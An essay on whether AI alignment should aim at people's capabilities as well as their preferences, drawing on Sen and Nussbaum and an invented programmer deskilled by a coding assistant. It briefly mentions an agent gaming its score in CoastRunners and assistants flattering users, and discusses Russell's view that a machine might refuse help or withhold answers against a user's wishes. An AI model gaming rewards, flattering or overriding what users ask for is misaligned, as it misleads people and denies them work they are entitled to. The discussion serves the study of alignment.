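# Should AI alignment aim at people's capabilities as well as their preferences?

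## What alignment usually aims at, and what human capability would add

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people intend or value. Its central worry is older than the field. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 urged anyone giving a machine a purpose to be sure it was the purpose they really desired. Most current methods infer that purpose from what people say, choose or rate. Some researchers want AI systems to also support what people are able to do, so that years of help do not leave them less able.

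An invented case helps distinguish these aims. A junior programmer gets an AI coding assistant on her first day at a company. For a year she asks it for code that works, gets it, presses the thumbs-up button and moves on to the next job. She is pleased throughout. Then the assistant goes offline for an afternoon, a program she delivered months ago breaks, and she cannot find the fault.

The bad afternoon does not settle whether the assistant was aligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself show misalignment, because almost any harm looks "unintended" once people fill in the intention afterwards. He compares negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Suppose, he writes, that an AI system had invented the Transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models) in 2000.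 Judged by what was known then, the system was aligned. If Transformers later did severe harm, a judge looking only at consequences would have to call it misaligned. We therefore need to define what alignment aims at before judging whether a system is aligned. Großmann adds that judging by consequences leaves the time horizon unclear. The verdict in the programmer's case depends on that horizon, since at the end of any single day the assistant had done well. He also concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but one can accept his point about defining the target first without accepting that conclusion.

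### The usual targets

The least demanding target is reliability. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage in which a system counts as aligned when it dependably carries out the tasks its users give it. The programmer's assistant meets this standard every day of the year. Gabriel distinguishes six richer targets, and they lead to different conclusions about her case.

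| Target | What the system does | The programmer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Aligned: she asked for working code and got it |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by what she tells it | Aligned if she meant only the code; unclear if she also meant to learn the trade |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Aligned: she came back every day |
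| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and well informed | Depends on whether she would have accepted the loss had she foreseen it |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively good for her | Probably misaligned, if the skill matters to how her life goes |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | Depends on whose values, and on what they imply about learning a trade |

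The usual reason for aligning AI with intentions rather than instructions is that machines can take instructions too literally. In Gabriel's example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. The programmer's assistant, by contrast, understood her perfectly well.

Her intentions are harder to define. Großmann points out that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. She wanted the job done by five o'clock. Presumably she also had a vaguer wish to become a good programmer, though she never told the assistant. Two designers who chose different meanings of the word could build quite different assistants and both claim to have aligned them with her intentions.

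Alignment to informed preferences would depend on what she would have chosen on her first day, given an honest forecast. She might have asked for hints instead of finished code, or she might have taken the code because she planned to move into management within the year. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) observes that preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, and a newcomer understands very little about learning slowly.

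The alignment literature already comes close to human capability when it considers aligning AI with people's interests or well-being. Gabriel counts education and autonomy among the goods that make up well-being, and he cites the economist Amartya Sen for the view that welfare stems from being able to exercise certain core capabilities. Capability is therefore not a new idea in alignment. But Gabriel does not think interests are enough, because an action such as stealing can be in my interest without my being entitled to do it. He concludes that AI should be aligned with values, or more precisely with principles that people who disagree about morality could each accept for their own reasons.

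Of the six targets, existing efforts lean heavily on preferences, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). For example, they give users what their clicks suggest they want, even though a click may neither benefit the person nor reflect what they value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises research described as value alignment for turning observed preferences into a score to maximise and rarely defining values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour, could represent any of the six targets with minor changes. Which target it represents depends largely on how developers learn the function from people.

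*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the dominant practice "preferentist" and proposes aligning broad personal assistants with the ideal of a good assistant, whose standards the people affected would negotiate among themselves. How an assistant should help the programmer would then depend on what people expect of someone who assists a trainee. A senior colleague who answered every question with finished code would strike many as a poor mentor. The programmer's employer may reply that it paid for a tool and already has mentors.

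### From a rating to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way of putting preferences into a language model. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model on examples of questions and answers until it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Then they collect human judgements. Typically a labeller reads a prompt and two answers and marks which is better, sometimes on an eight-point scale that records how strongly they prefer it, though developers usually train only on which answer was preferred. Many products also collect a thumbs up or down on a single answer, as the programmer's does. The developers use a large number of these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which estimates, as a single number, how good people would find a piece of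 text. In the last step, the assistant writes many answers to practice prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make text like the high-scoring answers more likely.

In Lambert's account, a winning answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Lambert also notes that labellers normally judge only the final reply in a conversation of several turns. The reward model therefore learns to predict how people react to a text at about the time they read it. The data can include the programmer's thumbs-up, but it can't easily include her helpless afternoon in the twelfth month, because that afternoon doesn't belong to any one answer.

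Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that reward models represent judgements about one context, such as how well a response follows its instructions, and not what people prefer across contexts over an extended period. They think this is acceptable for a system with a narrow job. The programmer's assistant seemed to have a narrow job on the first day. By the end of the year it was involved in nearly everything she did at work, but nobody had changed its objective.

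RLHF is now one part of this stage of training. Lambert lists it alongside feedback from other AI models and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, replaces the human judge. The natural check for code is to run it. This makes the programmer more likely to get code that works, but a passed test carries even less information about her than her thumbs-up or thumbs-down did.

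An assistance game is a formal model in which a human and a machine act in the same environment and share one goal, which only the human knows at the start. The machine's score depends on the true goal rather than on anybody's rating, so it can do better by asking questions and accepting corrections, but not by deceiving a rater. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built such a game in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The assistant has to infer from the human's actions which house the human wants, out of more than 10^400 possible goals. When their trained assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, the assistant lowered the rest of the walls to the right height.

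Laidlaw and colleagues first measured the benefit with a simulated player. The player alone completed about 71% of the house using 200 building actions. The player and assistant together completed about 80%, with the player using only 158. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with help. The researchers count fewer human actions as a success, which seems right for a toy house, but some of the actions an assistant saves a trainee programmer would have been practice.

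The assistance game framework leaves open what the shared goal contains, so this is not a flaw in the framework itself. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the goal in a coding task could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. An assistant that writes all the code itself does very well by that goal. If the goal also included the programmer's ability to debug a year later, the same assistant might do badly, but someone would have to add that ability to the goal and give the assistant a way to find out about it.

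### Fasting and starving

The proposal takes its vocabulary from the capability approach, a way of judging how well people's lives are going. Sen began the approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed her own version. A standard example of the approach compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, both may be in the same nutritional state, but fasting is a choice not to eat. Measuring only their nutrition would miss this difference.

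A functioning, in Sen's terms, is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in a strike. A capability is a functioning that is really open to the person, whether or not they take it up. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, stress both halves of the idea: the functioning must be concretely feasible, and the person must be free to choose it. A right on paper does not suffice, and neither do goods alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* explains that people differ in how well they can turn the same resources into real opportunities, so a count of who owns what says little about what each of them can do. (AI developers also use the word "capability" for what a model can do. Sen's term applies only to people.)

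A second programmer at the next desk uses the same assistant, delivers the same working code and is equally pleased. But when the assistant goes offline, she finds the fault herself. For the whole year the two women had the same functioning, delivering working code, but different capabilities. Neither their ratings nor their daily output would have shown this difference.

Aiming at capability would also require attention to what people can do for themselves, which the older target of interest or well-being does not. A system that pursues someone's interest may handle everything for her, provided that things turn out well, but one that aims at her capability has to take into account whether she could handle things herself, and let her decide whether to do so. Nussbaum insists that people be free to exercise a capability or not, writing that "the choice is theirs" (quoted in Ratti and Graves).

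### The proposal, and the case for leaving people alone

In its weak form, the proposal is that an AI system should not erode what people can do. Applying it requires a baseline. If the programmer could trace simple faults when she joined and no longer can, she has lost a skill. If she never could, she has missed a skill that a year of ordinary work would probably have taught her. The word "deskilling" covers both cases. A designer who wants the weak form to cover the missed skill has to compare her with how she would have developed without the assistant, which nobody can observe.

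*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is close to this weak form. It develops a Sen-inspired measure of human power based on people's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whatever they actually want. It also defends a duty to empower others, especially those with little power, and not just to preserve the power they have.

Under the strong form, AI systems should enhance what people can do. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for something close to this. It says the field has understandably concentrated on preventing failures, but a system can satisfy a growing checklist of constraints and still have subtle faults, such as flattering its users. It therefore calls for systems that also understand, model and enhance human flourishing. Flourishing is broader than capability because it includes how a person's life actually goes. Under the strong form, an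 assistant that left the programmer's skills unchanged would fall short, even if she had never asked it to teach her anything.

Opponents can say that a system should give people what they want and leave their development to them. The programmer is an adult who may have better uses for the time she saved, and she may judge, perhaps correctly, that debugging by hand is a skill with little future. An assistant that holds back an answer to make her practise treats a customer as a pupil. Gabriel does not take this side, but one of his arguments helps it. He argues that designing AI around a single moral doctrine imposes values on people who reject them, and that with powerful technology this could lead to domination. A developer's list of abilities worth having seems open to the same objection.

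Defenders will answer that aiming at capability leaves the choice with her, since she may keep the ability and never use it. That answer works better for some capabilities than for others. Someone can skip elections for years and still be able to vote, but staying able to debug usually takes practice, so protecting that capability may mean asking her to do some debugging herself.

A designer who is considering such an aim has to settle these questions, roughly in this order:

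1. Which capabilities count, and does being able to debug with the assistant at hand count as being able to debug?
2. Do people's preferences, properly understood, already cover those capabilities?
3. How good is the evidence that getting what one asks for weakens skill, and how could many harmless-looking answers add up to such a loss?
4. May a system ever protect a person's capability against her present wishes?
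5. What should stand for capability in the formal model: a goal the system learns from people, or a direct measure of their power to act?
6. How would a developer build the aim into an assistant, and how could anyone check after a year that it had worked?

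## Deciding which capabilities count, and whether tools count towards them

After a year of working with an AI assistant, a programmer finds most faults in minutes but can't find the fault in her own program when the assistant is offline. Whether she is able to debug depends on whether a designer means her unaided skill, which has declined over the year, or her performance with the tool, which is better than ever. Sen's concept of capability is wider than both, since it covers all the lives open to her and counts debugging only for what it lets her do or be. A designer may also care less about debugging than about the general capacities behind it, such as reasoning, judgment, getting on with other people and sticking at something difficult. A year of help can raise some of these and lower others. A developer's promise to protect "human capability" therefore means little unless it specifies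 which capabilities it covers.

### Sen's capability set, with numbers

Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set out the formula that Sen proposed in 1985. It starts with goods. A person has a bundle of goods x, and a function c gives the useful characteristics of that bundle (for a bicycle, roughly, that it carries someone faster than walking). What she gets out of those characteristics depends on her. A "utilization function" f turns them into functionings, and she picks f from F, the set of ways of using things that are feasible for her. Two people may own the same bicycle, but if one of them has a disability that limits her cycling, their Fs differ and the bicycle takes her less far. Finally, X is the set of all the bundles she could get hold of. Her capability set Q is then

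Q = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X }

Q contains every combination of functionings b that she could achieve by using something available to her in a way open to her.

Suppose the only functionings that matter in the programmer's case are how many programs she finishes in a week and whether she gets home by six. On her first day, with only a laptop, she can finish at most one program a week if she gets home by six, or two if she stays late. Over the year her unaided skill declines, which changes F. Without help, she can now finish none if she gets home by six and at most one if she stays late. But X now includes the assistant, which lets her finish up to two more programs a week whether or not she stays late.

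| Situation | Programs a week, home by six | Programs a week, staying late | Combinations in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day, laptop only | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 5 |
| After a year, with the assistant | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 7 |
| After a year, assistant offline | 0 | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| With the assistant, had she kept her skill | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 9 |

With the assistant, Q contains all five of her first-day combinations and two new ones, including two programs a week with every evening free. Her capability in Sen's sense has grown, although her unaided skill has fallen. A designer who aimed only at the capability set would call the assistant a success, and would be right for as long as the assistant stays in X. When it goes offline, she has fewer options than on the day she joined. The last row shows that losing the skill leaves her worse off in some way even when the assistant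 is available.

These counts are crude. They treat staying late and finishing nothing as an option like any other, whereas Sen wrote of "the different things a person has reason to value doing or being" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *The helicopter view*, 2014). Basu and López-Calva also point out that a person's capability can increase while her utility falls. And two sets are easy to compare only when one contains the other. Suppose the designer adds a third functioning, finishing a program that is all her own work. On her first day she could finish one of those and be home by six. Now she can't, though she can do other things that she couldn't do then. Neither set contains the other, so no formula will rank them until somebody decides how much "all her own work" matters.

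### With a list or without one

One way to decide is to fix in advance which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten that she thinks a life with dignity requires:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health, including food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, cultivated by an adequate education.
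5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and form attachments.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the planning of one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with others and having the social bases of self-respect.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, through political participation, property, and work that uses practical reason.

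Nussbaum's list includes literacy and basic mathematical and scientific training under its fourth item, but it does not include debugging. The tenth item might apply to a job that had been reduced to passing requests to a machine, though Nussbaum was not writing about AI.

A designer who adopts this list commits to ten minimum levels, and a surplus in one doesn't make up for a shortfall in another. Nussbaum compares the central capabilities to side-constraints: nobody may take them away to increase overall well-being. The usual reward model is a poor fit for these constraints because it reduces everything to one number. The designer also has to leave the use of each ability up to the person, as Nussbaum insists. But she wrote for constitutions and governments, and left the items abstract so that each society could fill in the details. As Ratti and Graves note, it isn't clear where her thresholds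 lie. Somebody would still have to specify how an assistant affects a person's practical reason and how much of that effect is acceptable.

Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, argues against a "fixed and final" list of capabilities for every purpose. He wants public discussion to select and weigh capabilities in each context. Baujard and Gilardone (2015) go further in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, arguing that anyone who merely replaces utility with capability and adds up the results has misunderstood him, because he requires the people concerned to help define what counts. On their reading, a developer that computed Q from functionings it chose itself would not be following Sen, however good its mathematics. Following him would mean asking trainees, employers and the people who depend on the software what counts, and asking again when the tool or the job changes.

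Nussbaum objects that freedom in general gives no guidance, because freedoms conflict and some hardly matter. A business's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment, and she counts the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet as neither very good nor very bad. *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson, 2015) argues that Sen's procedure isn't neutral about content, because it treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated. If so, even a designer who follows Sen starts with one capability already fixed, the ability to take part in the discussion.

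Survey work by David Clark, a development researcher, suggests that the two positions are closer in practice than in theory. He found that most people would probably endorse most of the capabilities Sen and Nussbaum name, but that such accounts leave out many things people may have reason to value. A short fixed list of minimum levels, with consultation about everything else, would fit that finding better than either position alone.

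### Capacities and their surroundings

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (*AI & Society*), separates skills, meaning expertise in a domain such as basket-weaving or coding, from core human capacities. She would not worry much about losing debugging skills as such, because losing a skill may be harmless, whereas weakened capacities are always a cause for worry. Her core capacities are epistemic (forming beliefs and judging what to do), social and moral, creative, and volitional (the will to persevere, which people need to develop the others).

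Ferdman bases this on developmental perfectionism, the theory that exercising these capacities well is part of what makes a life go well. On this view, reaching the summit of Everest is valuable because of the climb, so someone who arrives by helicopter misses that value.

People develop capacities slowly, by practising, making mistakes and learning from others who value them. All of this depends on their surroundings. Ferdman calls an environment "capacity-hostile" when it offers few invitations to exercise the capacities and discourages people from making up the loss elsewhere. She therefore calls deskilling structural. Individuals would have to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she borrows, to resist it. Users can already ask a chatbot to make them less dependent on it, but she expects ordinary users mostly won't.

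The programmer's office could become hostile in this sense without anyone intending it. If her senior colleagues also hand their debugging to the assistant, nobody is left to show her how to debug. If her manager sets deadlines based on the assistant's pace, she has no time to learn on her own. The Social Europe commentary *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* describes the same process in institutions, where the savings are immediate but nobody's objectives include making sure the institution could still function without the system in five years.

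Ferdman accepts automation such as washing machines, which free people from drudgery, and sees no harm in using an assistant to work out a daily schedule. She worries about assistants that take over writing, searching, planning and deciding together, so that users follow plans and no longer form them. A designer who accepts this account has to look at everything the assistant takes over and change its default behaviour, because an optional "teach me" button would mostly serve the superheroes. Ferdman suggests assistants that openly guide users to disengage and plan for themselves.

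Someone who thinks a life goes well when people get what they want needn't agree that following a good plan is worse than making one. People could also lose many particular skills without losing a general capacity. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note that research on cognitive training has generally found highly task-specific gains and little broad improvement. If practising one task does so little for general ability, giving up that task may do it little harm. That inference is weaker for people who hand over tasks across most of their lives for years, which is the case Ferdman has in mind. Her argument gives designers a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the damage has happened.

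### The case for letting skills go

New technologies have long made some skills obsolete. According to Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, gunpowder put archers and swordsmen out of work, the printing press replaced scribes, and the personal computer replaced secretaries. Few people now would give up printing to bring back scribes. Some warnings about lost skills were also wrong. Critics of classroom calculators predicted that they would ruin students' arithmetic, but according to Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes*, research generally showed that students with sustained access used a wider range of approaches to problems.

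The complaint is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, which contains an Egyptian story about the invention of writing. The god Theuth presents writing as an aid to memory. King Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks and stop practising their memory, and that they will seem wise without being so. Thamus may have been right about memory, but writing made so many other things possible that hardly anyone would give it up.

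Socrates adds that written words cannot answer questions and always say the same thing. An AI assistant does answer questions, so in that respect the criticism doesn't apply to it. But a reader of a book has to do her own reasoning, while the programmer can hand that over to the assistant as well. The comparison with writing shows that losing a skill can be worth it, but not that it always will be.

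On a philosophical version of the case, the programmer has lost nothing. According to the extended-mind view, which the philosopher Andy Clark has developed for decades, things outside the skull can be part of a person's mind. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells the example that he and David Chalmers made famous. Inga remembers where the Museum of Modern Art is. Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks it up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that both already believe the museum is there, and that they just store the belief in different places.

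Tools can also do something the brain does badly alone. *From computers to cultivation* gives the example of multiplying very large numbers with pencil and paper. Measuring how well the programmer debugs without her assistant would then be like measuring how well a mathematician calculates without paper. The result would tell us little about the programmer as she lives and works.

However, the view sets conditions, and *Enacting Media* gives reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility as examples. Generative AI is also a less obvious case than a notebook, because it produces content that its user never had in mind. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coins "midtended" for work that falls between what a person directs from within and what an external process extends.

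People who accept the view can still worry about passivity. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue from this view and warn that generative AI tools could reduce students' cognitive activity. Clark himself, in an interview on Dropbox's company blog, says he wants to understand when technologies enhance the mind and when they fail to.

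### When the tool is withdrawn, priced, altered or wrong

Whether the assistant belongs to the programmer's ability therefore depends on facts about the assistant. Sen's formula helps to locate them.

Otto, the man with memory loss in "The Extended Mind", can keep his notebook in his pocket and make a copy of it. A user of a hosted AI assistant has less control, because the company can switch it off at any time and so remove it from the resources available to her. If a rival product does the same job, she loses an afternoon switching to it, but if a network failure makes every assistant unavailable, she has only her unaided skill.

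If the price of an AI assistant rises, a user can still buy it, but she has less left for everything else. The more of her own skill she has lost, the more the supplier can charge her, because she can't do without the assistant. Pencil makers never had this power over people who do arithmetic.

The supplier may also alter the assistant, which changes c. An update might make it better at new programs and worse at old ones like hers. The address in Otto's notebook, by contrast, stays the same unless he changes it.

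Errors are harder to deal with because nothing visibly stops working. Someone who cannot tell a faulty program from a sound one can go on believing that her capability set is larger than it is.

A pocket calculator is cheap, many firms make it, it doesn't change, and it is very rarely wrong, so it seems fair to count long multiplication with a calculator as something a person can do. An AI model that the programmer runs on her own computer would protect her from withdrawal, price rises and alteration, but not from error. A hosted assistant leaves her exposed to all four, so a designer should count her performance with it as only partly hers.

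A supplier that relies on the extended-mind view also takes on heavy obligations. If the assistant is part of the programmer's mind, switching it off or quietly changing it alters her mind, so the supplier can't treat either as an ordinary product decision.

### Skills that people need to check AI systems

Some skills have a special claim to protection because people need them to notice when AI systems make mistakes that matter. Noticing a mistake often takes skill in the same field, and people keep such skill only by practising it. But AI systems take over the routine work in which people used to practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. As Ferdman recounts, she observed that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. If automation leaves people only the exceptions, they lose the practice they need to handle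 them.

Natali and colleagues warn in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) that when AI systems consistently supply the answer, junior doctors may never learn to judge independently, because they don't work through difficult cases themselves. Eventually, a generation of clinicians may be less prepared to work without AI.

This argument doesn't depend on what the doctor or the programmer wants for herself, because patients and users bear the cost of an unnoticed mistake. Several things would weaken it, though:

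- Checking may be easier than doing. Someone can run a program against a set of tests without being able to write it. But tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.
- Other machines may do the checking. This helps if their mistakes are independent of the first system's, and people still need some ground for trusting the checker.
- A few experts may be enough. Society needs people who can debug, but not every programmer has to be one of them. The experts would need regular practice, and somebody would have to pay for it.
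- Human checks may stop adding anything. If a system became so much better than its supervisors that they overruled it wrongly more often than rightly, their skill would no longer protect anyone in that task.

How strongly the argument applies therefore varies by field and will change as systems improve. It is strongest where mistakes do serious harm, automatic checks are poor, and skilled people still catch errors that the system misses. It supports making sure that enough people keep the skill, which is much less demanding than making sure everyone does.

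### Sorting skills: keep, let go, or leave to the user

People tend to lose skills without having decided to. The information systems researcher Kevin Crowston, whose advice Poznań University of Economics and Business' *What we lose when we stop practising* reports, suggests starting from the knowledge that deskilling exists and then choosing which skills to keep and which to hand to the tool. A designer can make that choice for each skill an assistant might replace by asking these questions in order:

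1. Would losing the skill leave someone unable to reason, judge, relate to others or direct her own life, with nothing else in her life that exercises the same capacity? If so, keep it, in everyone.
2. Do other people depend on somebody noticing the tool's mistakes, and does noticing take this skill? If so, keep it, in enough people.
3. If the tool disappeared, became expensive or changed, would serious harm follow before people could switch or relearn? If so, keep it, again in enough people.
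4. If the answers so far are no, is the tool as dependable as a calculator? If so, let the skill go. If not, the user bears the risk, so leave the choice to her and tell her what the risk is.

The answer also determines what to measure. The designer should track unaided performance for skills worth keeping, but performance with the tool is enough for skills people don't need to keep. Where the user decides, the designer should measure whichever of the two she says she cares about.

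| Skill | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large numbers by hand | Calculators are cheap, steady and very rarely wrong | Let go |
| Forming one's own plans in life | It is part of practical reason, and no tool can stand in for it | Keep, in everyone |
| Diagnosing without AI | Patients depend on someone noticing errors | Keep, in enough doctors |
| Finding the way without a navigation app | On most trips, a failure costs only the traveller some time | Leave to the user |

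The company's customers depend on someone being able to repair the software when the assistant is down or mistaken, so the company needs several programmers who can debug without it, and must give them faults to practise on. If this programmer will be one of them, her assistant should sometimes leave the fault for her to find. Otherwise, if debugging matters only to her career and not to anyone's safety, she should decide whether to practise it. She should be able to make that choice on her first day, before the skill has faded or failed to form.

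## Whether preferences already include capability

Leaving a skill to the user means relying on her preferences to protect it, and perhaps preferences could protect every capability worth having. If people want to stay competent, a system that really served their preferences would help them do so, and its designer would not need to make capability a separate aim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a well-known version of this argument and has also given some of the best reasons to doubt it.

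### The case that preferences are enough

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes three principles for AI: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. According to the forum summary *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, Russell means preferences about entire lives: if you could try out two complete versions of your life, you would know which you preferred, or that you didn't mind.

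The programmer who can't debug without her assistant liked each answer it gave her. But suppose she could compare two whole careers, one in which she learns to debug and one in which she never does. If she preferred the first, a machine that served her preferences in Russell's sense would have a reason to help her learn.

Russell illustrates the danger of human enfeeblement with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people depend on a machine that meets all their needs, understand it less and less, and can't repair it as it decays. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he says his first principle already covers this danger, because in the long run people don't want to be enfeebled. A properly designed machine would therefore sometimes refuse to help, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's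 shoelaces.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to add capability to the target. If the user, looking at her life as a whole, wants the ability they propose to protect, then a system that serves her preferences already has a reason to protect it. If she doesn't want it, adding it makes the system serve somebody else's idea of her life.

Preferences also settle how to rank two sets of options when neither contains the other, which Sen's formula leaves open. Her preferences could determine how much "all her own work" matters compared with a free evening. They can also justify keeping a skill she doesn't expect to use. She can't be sure what job she will want in ten years or what the assistant will cost by then, so she may want to keep her options open, much as people buy insurance they hope never to use.

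### What a better-informed person would want

Actual preferences often rest on mistakes, so defenders of this view usually appeal to idealised ones. The philosopher Peter Railton gave a standard example in his 1986 article "Moral Realism". Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse, while clear liquids would help. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", the same man with full knowledge of his condition. On Railton's account, Lonnie's good is whatever Lonnie-Plus would want him to want.

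Lonnie-Plus is choosing for Lonnie and not for himself, which matters when the preference is for a skill. A fully informed version of the programmer would already know where every fault in her code was, so she would not want the skill of debugging for herself. She might still want it for the real programmer, who has to face faults without that knowledge.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to AI. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. A helper could tell him about box B, show him inside both boxes, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The helper could also let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care with boxes in future. If the helper moves the diamond, Fred gets it today but learns nothing about boxes, which is rather like the programmer's year with her assistant.

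Yudkowsky then extends the idea from Fred to humankind, proposing that a very powerful AI act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together", insofar as those wishes agree. He includes growing up together so that the AI doesn't model the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. The phrase doesn't commit the AI to developing actual people, because the growing up takes place only in its model. The AI could work out what a wiser humanity would want and then provide it, while actual people became no wiser. The extrapolation might well show that a wiser humanity would want actual people to stay capable, but the phrase doesn't guarantee that result.

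Other parts of the proposal do more for capability. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait when humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. He also wants much more agreement for the AI to steer people towards a particular future than for it to stop something they would predictably regret. That rule would make it easier to justify preventing the erosion of a skill than trying to improve people, so his proposal suits the weak form of a capability aim better than the strong one.

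Yudkowsky also cautions that in ordinary life, a person helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to after an explanation. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". By this standard, an assistant could warn the programmer that she was losing practice, but it couldn't withhold the code if she then asked again. Yudkowsky adds that genies need different precautions from humans. He wouldn't call it help to give Fred a genie that explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway.

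Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that this approach is "volitional all the way down", since the right answer is still whatever humanity would want. They prefer a fixed floor for AI systems: competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. This is the AI's competence, not people's, but they defend the floor on the grounds that almost any goal depends on such things. One could defend some human capabilities, such as reasoning, in the same way, since becoming worse at reasoning rarely helps anyone's plans.

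### When ratings capture only the moment

Ratings record reactions to one answer at a time, which are very different from preferences over whole lives. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) calls the reliance on such signals "alignment myopia" and compares the immediate value of AI with its possible long-term harms in four areas: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. In social health, for example, someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot may go into the real one with more confidence, but someone who keeps handing such problems to the chatbot may lose the skills that relationships need. Both users might rate the chatbot highly at the time.

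Better measurement could fix much of this. A developer could ask users what they hope to be able to do in a year, and ask them again at the end of it. Denton and colleagues point out that studies that follow the same people over time are hard to scale. It is also hard to trace an outcome to a model's behaviour when so much else is happening in a user's life. These problems make it harder to find out what people want over a long period, but they don't show that developers should aim at something else.

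A longer period doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing throughout. Denton and colleagues take this lesson from recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or posts people see. Early systems maximised clicks, views and likes. When researchers and platforms saw that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests, they turned to long-term value, but they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the product. Such measures can miss addiction or even make it worse. A programmer who can't work without her assistant would count as a great success by this standard, because she would renew her subscription every year.

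I think Denton and colleagues argue for both a new alignment target and a longer horizon, though their paper's title and much of its language concern the horizon. They want alignment to move beyond preference optimisation and actively support long-term well-being. Their account of well-being includes capacities such as learning and critical thinking, so losing a skill would count as a harm. But they would weigh that harm against the immediate value of help, and they don't single out capability as something to protect for its own sake.

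They also ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values, rather than proposing a single fixed conception of long-term welfare to replace immediate preferences. Someone who believes in idealised preferences could accept nearly all of this by reading "well-being" as whatever people would want for themselves on reflection. The paper makes a good case against momentary ratings but does not refute the case for idealised preferences.

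### When people don't foresee the loss

Asking the programmer on the first day about the year ahead would have helped only if she could predict how it would go. She may have assumed that reading the assistant's code would teach her as much as writing her own, or that she could learn debugging later in a week or two. With either belief, she might sincerely say that she wanted to become a good programmer and still choose finished code every time.

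Idealisation seems well suited to this problem. The programmer's mistake is like Fred's, but about her own future rather than the contents of a box. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe existing work on systems that aim at what a person would prefer with better information, and suggest that such systems might also infer what she would want after more thought. Kazeev and Phan similarly call for AI systems to learn what people would prefer given accurate information about consequences. For the programmer, a system would have to forecast how quickly her skill would fade, or whether it would fail to form, under different ways of using the assistant. The forecast can only be as good as the evidence on skill loss, but where that evidence is good, the assistant can simply tell her the forecast.

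Some people will foresee the loss and take the finished code anyway. Kazeev and Phan note that people consistently report valuing competence and autonomy, yet often choose immediate rewards over what they would prefer on reflection. A defender of preferences can reply that the reflective preference is the one that counts. Yudkowsky allows for this too, because he wants the AI to take into account that we sometimes want things we don't want to want.

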